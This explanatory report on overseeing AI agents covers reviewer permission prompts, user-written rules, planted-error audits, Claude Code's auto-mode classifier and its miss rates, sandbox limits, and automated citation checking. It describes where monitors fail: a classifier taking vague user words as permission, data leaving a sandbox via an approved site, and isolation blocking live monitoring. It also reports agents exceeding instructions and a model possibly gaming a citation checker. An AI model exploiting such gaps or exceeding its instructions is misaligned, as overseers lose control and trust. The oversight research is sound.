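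Hossain and colleagues designed a prompt that quotes the user's original restriction, names the file and recipient, and states the combined effect in plain words. In this case, the prompt states that the attachment contains raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It links to the log entries that support this statement and leaves the reviewer to judge whether sending the attachment would break the restriction.

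They compared it with three other prompts in a study of 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each prompt. Each volunteer made 12 decisions (960 in total), half of them on forbidden actions.

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
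| Details, restriction and chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The comparison between the last two rows isolates the effect of organising those facts, and it is inconclusive. After adjustment, the consequence view reduced approvals of forbidden actions by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95 percent interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 with either version.

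The fuller prompts take about twice as long to answer as short descriptions. At 50 prompts a day, the consequence view would take about 28 minutes instead of 14. People might also stop reading the statements, because a user at work might see hundreds of harmless ones before one that matters, whereas half of the requests in the study were forbidden.

The consequence view also makes the reviewer depend on the software that writes the statement. The statements in the study were all correct, but in a separate test the monitoring software behind the design detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported insufficient evidence for six. If reviewers approved every action in the 11 percent of cases it didn't detect, they would refuse about 68 percent of forbidden actions overall, the same as with the chronological log. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing whether reviewers notice when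 a statement is wrong.

The monitor can also block actions automatically. This prevented most forbidden effects, and each of the two agents tested completed four fewer of 120 legitimate tasks. But when the monitor had incomplete records and blocked whatever it couldn't assess, the completion rate for legitimate tasks fell to 76.7 percent.

### Rules that users write in advance

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, and found that the commercial agents often made users choose between frequent prompts and automatic review they could hardly inspect or control. Rules that users write in advance could avoid both problems, but in Yan's August 2026 experiment, users with such rules stopped fewer unrequested actions than users who answered a prompt for every action.

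The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to 10.9 on average. Participants who wrote rules spent 129 seconds on permissions, including setup time, compared with 142 seconds for those asked about everything, a difference that could be chance. The saving might grow over weeks of use, since people write a rule only once.

The main weakness was that most of the rules were "ask", which left the decision for later. The "never" rules blocked 31 unrequested actions, but also 11 that the day's tasks required. None of the tasks required the agent to read private information, so a "never" rule for it would not have blocked any required actions, but only 10 of 35 people chose one. Participants couldn't know this when they set the rule, so keeping the decision open was reasonable. Yan suggests that an interface show users examples of the actions that an "ask" rule would send back to them.

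A third group in the experiment tested whether fewer prompts alone would make people stricter. A model first reviewed each action, approved eight routine ones and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that the user hadn't requested. The 44 participants in this group were no stricter, refusing 53.9 percent of the unrequested actions, compared with 59.6 percent for people who answered all 18 prompts. Removing routine prompts might help more in long sessions, since 18 prompts are hardly enough to cause approval fatigue.

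Rules also need software that recognises which actions they cover. Yan built a system in which a language model sorts tools into categories such as deleting or spending. With a "never" rule in place, the system failed to stop 14 percent of the tools in the forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4 percent of the others. When the model sorted ten difficult tools again, it gave five of them different action labels. Participants in the experiment did not encounter these errors because Yan had checked the categories by hand.

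Narrower rules may be easier to commit to. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, built a system that offers a choice of limits with each approval. When an agent asks to search for prices, for example, the user can allow searches of one file or of the whole sales folder. Later searches within that limit go ahead, but a search outside it triggers a new prompt. Users can also set prohibitions that no later approval overrides.

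In 50 recorded agent sessions, the system detected 278 of 291 actions that crossed a limit. Sixteen people then tried it, and 15 preferred it to ordinary prompts. Participants granted limited standing permissions 3.5 times as often as they granted blanket ones in the ordinary design. These results don't show whether people choose sensible limits or refuse an action that crosses one. Someone who always picks the widest option to get rid of prompts will still grant something close to blanket permission.

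### Planted errors and random audits

Airport X-ray machines can insert pictures of weapons into images of real bags. When a screener flags one of these bags, the machine displays a message that the weapon was a test. It also alerts screeners when they miss a test image. This measures detection during ordinary work and gives screeners more targets to find.

An office that reviews AI recommendations could do the same with fictitious files. If one real file in 1,000 contains a serious error and the office adds 20 faulty files to every 1,000, reviewers will encounter an error in about one file in 49, and their workload will grow by 2 percent. The laboratory results on rare targets suggest that the higher frequency alone will not help much, since people missed many targets that appeared in one image in 100.

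The feedback may matter more. Students in the life-support experiment who had already seen the aid fail were less likely to accept a later wrong diagnosis. A planted error can provide that experience without harming anyone, but only if the reviewer learns about it afterwards.

The office also has to prevent missed planted errors from doing damage, for instance by having software remove fictitious applicants before any payment goes out. Reviewers who expect errors may raise more false alarms. They may also learn to recognise the planted errors, especially if the fake files share a style or repeat the same few mistakes. They could then score well on the test and still miss real errors. Copying the planted errors from past cases makes this less likely.

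Random audits, in which a second examiner reworks a sample of approved cases, can find kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. If 300 audits find no errors, the office can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of approved cases are wrong. At 20 minutes per case, 300 audits take 100 hours.

Auditors miss errors too. If two auditors examine the same cases separately, the overlap in what they find gives an estimate of the total:

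estimated errors = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

If one reviewer finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 8 of these are the same, the estimated total is 15. Together they have found 14 different errors, so they have probably missed one.

The formula assumes that the auditors miss errors independently, and it can be badly wrong if they don't. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same ones. The formula would put the number that both missed at 35, but the actual number was 110. An office can find out whether its auditors tend to miss the same errors by planting some in the audit sample as well.

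### How Claude Code's auto mode reviews actions

Auto mode lets a second AI model, the classifier, review an agent's actions and brings in the user only for exceptions. According to Anthropic's current documentation and its March 2026 account of the design, each action goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. It ignores permissions so broad that they cover almost any command, such as one for every Python program.
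2. It lets Claude read files and edit those in the project folder, with some exceptions, such as protected files. Programmers can usually review and undo edits through version control.
3. It sends nearly everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, to the classifier. A quick first pass answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the first pass objects, the classifier examines the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides.
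5. If the classifier still objects, Claude Code blocks the action and gives Claude the reason, and Claude looks for a safer approach.

The classifier reads the user's messages and Claude's actions, but not Claude's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages it opened. This prevents Claude from arguing for its own action and keeps instructions hidden in a web page from reaching the classifier, but it also removes some useful evidence. If Claude tries to cancel job "abc123", for instance, the classifier can't see whether Claude looked up the ID or made it up.

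In March, Anthropic published error rates for the two passes:

| | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 actions by Claude Code for Anthropic staff) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions allowed (52 real cases in which Claude exceeded its instructions) | 6.6% | 17% |

The second pass removes most false alarms but also misses more of the dangerous actions. Because there were only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

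In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated something the user had written as permission. A user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Yan notes that automated permission systems also missed some dangerous actions in an outside stress test that used deliberately ambiguous requests.

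Suppose that one in 1,000 actions is dangerous. At these error rates, out of 10,000 actions, the classifier would block about eight of the ten dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones. Someone who reviewed those 48 blocks would see a dangerous action about one time in six, instead of one time in 1,000. This is a much better use of their attention, but they would never see the two dangerous actions that the classifier allowed.

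Auto mode lists blocked actions in a menu, where the user can approve them, and returns to prompting the user only after repeated blocks. Approving the action in the prompt turns auto mode back on. If Claude Code is running without a user to answer the prompt, the current version blocks the action and lets Claude continue with other work, whereas the March design ended the run.

Users can change what the classifier allows through their messages. To approve a dangerous action, they have to name the specifics, such as the branch whose history Claude may overwrite. They can also set limits, such as "wait until I review before deploying". But the classifier rereads the conversation at each check, so a limit can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a written rule for anyone who needs a guarantee that a limit will hold. Each review also adds a short delay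 and, on some accounts, a charge for the extra computing.

In the earlier comparison of flagged sessions from real use, serious unrequested harm was more common with manual approval (6.3 percent) than in auto mode (2.4 percent). Anthropic drew the sessions from users who had agreed to share their data. A model scored each action from 0 to 10 for severity and for how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm meant a severity of at least 7, the level of deleting rows from a live database. Auto mode did better at every severity level Anthropic tested.

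The comparison wasn't randomised. Auto mode was not yet the default in May and June 2026, so its users had chosen it. Different flagging rates could also distort the result. If Anthropic's safety systems had flagged 2 percent of manual sessions and 6 percent of auto mode sessions, there would have been about 1.3 harmful flagged sessions per 1,000 manual sessions and 1.4 per 1,000 auto mode sessions. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates, so the comparison can't show which mode has more harm per session.

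*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* calls it circular to use one model to guard another, because whatever misleads the agent might also mislead the model that judges it. Hiding web pages and files from the classifier reduces this risk, but both models still rely on the user's words, which are often vague. One way to check the classifier is to plant dangerous commands, as Anthropic did in its experiment. The results will be informative only if some of the commands are ambiguous, because the classifier tends to fail on those.

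### Limiting the harm with a sandbox

A sandbox restricts what an agent can reach, so fewer of its actions need a check. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that Claude Code's sandbox lets commands change files only in the working folder and connect only to approved websites. Both limits are needed, because an agent with free access to the internet could send out any password it found on the machine, and one with free access to files could change the settings that confine it. The operating system enforces these limits, which also apply to any program that a command starts.

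According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84 percent. Commands to delete files outside the folder fail, so the sandbox doesn't have to recognise dangerous commands as a classifier does. It doesn't protect files inside the folder or prevent ordinary mistakes in the agent's work.

Someone has to set the sandbox's limits, and each new task may need access to another folder or website. A developer who tires of adjusting them may approve too much or run the command outside the sandbox. Anthropic uses a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own file system, for Claude Cowork, its product for office workers. It reasoned that people without technical training can't be expected to judge exceptions, so the boundary should be absolute.

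Isolation can also interfere with other oversight. Companies that tried Cowork found that their security software, which monitors employees' computers for suspicious activity, couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. A strong sandbox can therefore replace live monitoring with logs that someone has to remember to read.

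Sandboxes also have faults. An outside researcher found that data could leave Cowork through a website on its approved list. Anthropic observed that the standard components, which security engineers had tested for years, held up well, while the part it had built itself failed. Outsiders can look for such faults only if they know how a sandbox works. Willison (2026) complained that sandbox products rarely come with thorough documentation, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. He praised Anthropic's account as an exception. Anthropic has also published the code for Claude Code's sandbox.

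### Checking citations by machine

Software can check citations before an answer reaches the reader. It can look up whether the source exists, search the page for any quoted words, and have a language model judge whether the page supports the claim. The first two checks seldom require judgment, but they don't show whether the page supports the claim.

Judging whether a source supports a claim is less certain but could save readers a lot of work. Suppose that 131 of 1,000 citations misrepresent their source, the rate for the Claude Sonnet model in one of the audits. A checker that flagged 90 percent of these and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the sound ones would flag about 118 faulty citations and 43 sound ones. A reader who opened only flagged citations would find a fault in nearly three out of four, compared with about one in eight if they opened citations at random. Among the unflagged citations,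 1.6 percent would be faulty.

The system could send flagged citations back to the model that wrote the answer, so that it can find a better source or withdraw the claim before anyone reads it. This makes checking the default, but it could push the model toward satisfying the checker instead of the reader. The model might make a claim so vague that almost any page supports it. Fetching and reading every cited page also takes time and computing, and false alarms could lead the model to withdraw accurate claims.

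A "citations checked" label would probably make readers trust an answer more and open even fewer sources. That would be reasonable if the checker performed as well as the one in the example, but not if it confirmed only that the links worked. The label should therefore specify what the software checked.

Developers can test such a checker by taking claims that people have confirmed against a source, planting errors in them, such as a changed number or a removed "not", and counting how many the checker flags. In the earlier test of an AI system that looks for mistakes in research papers, 83 percent of the mistakes it flagged were real, but it found only 60 percent of the planted ones. A developer could not have learned the second figure by looking only at the flagged cases.
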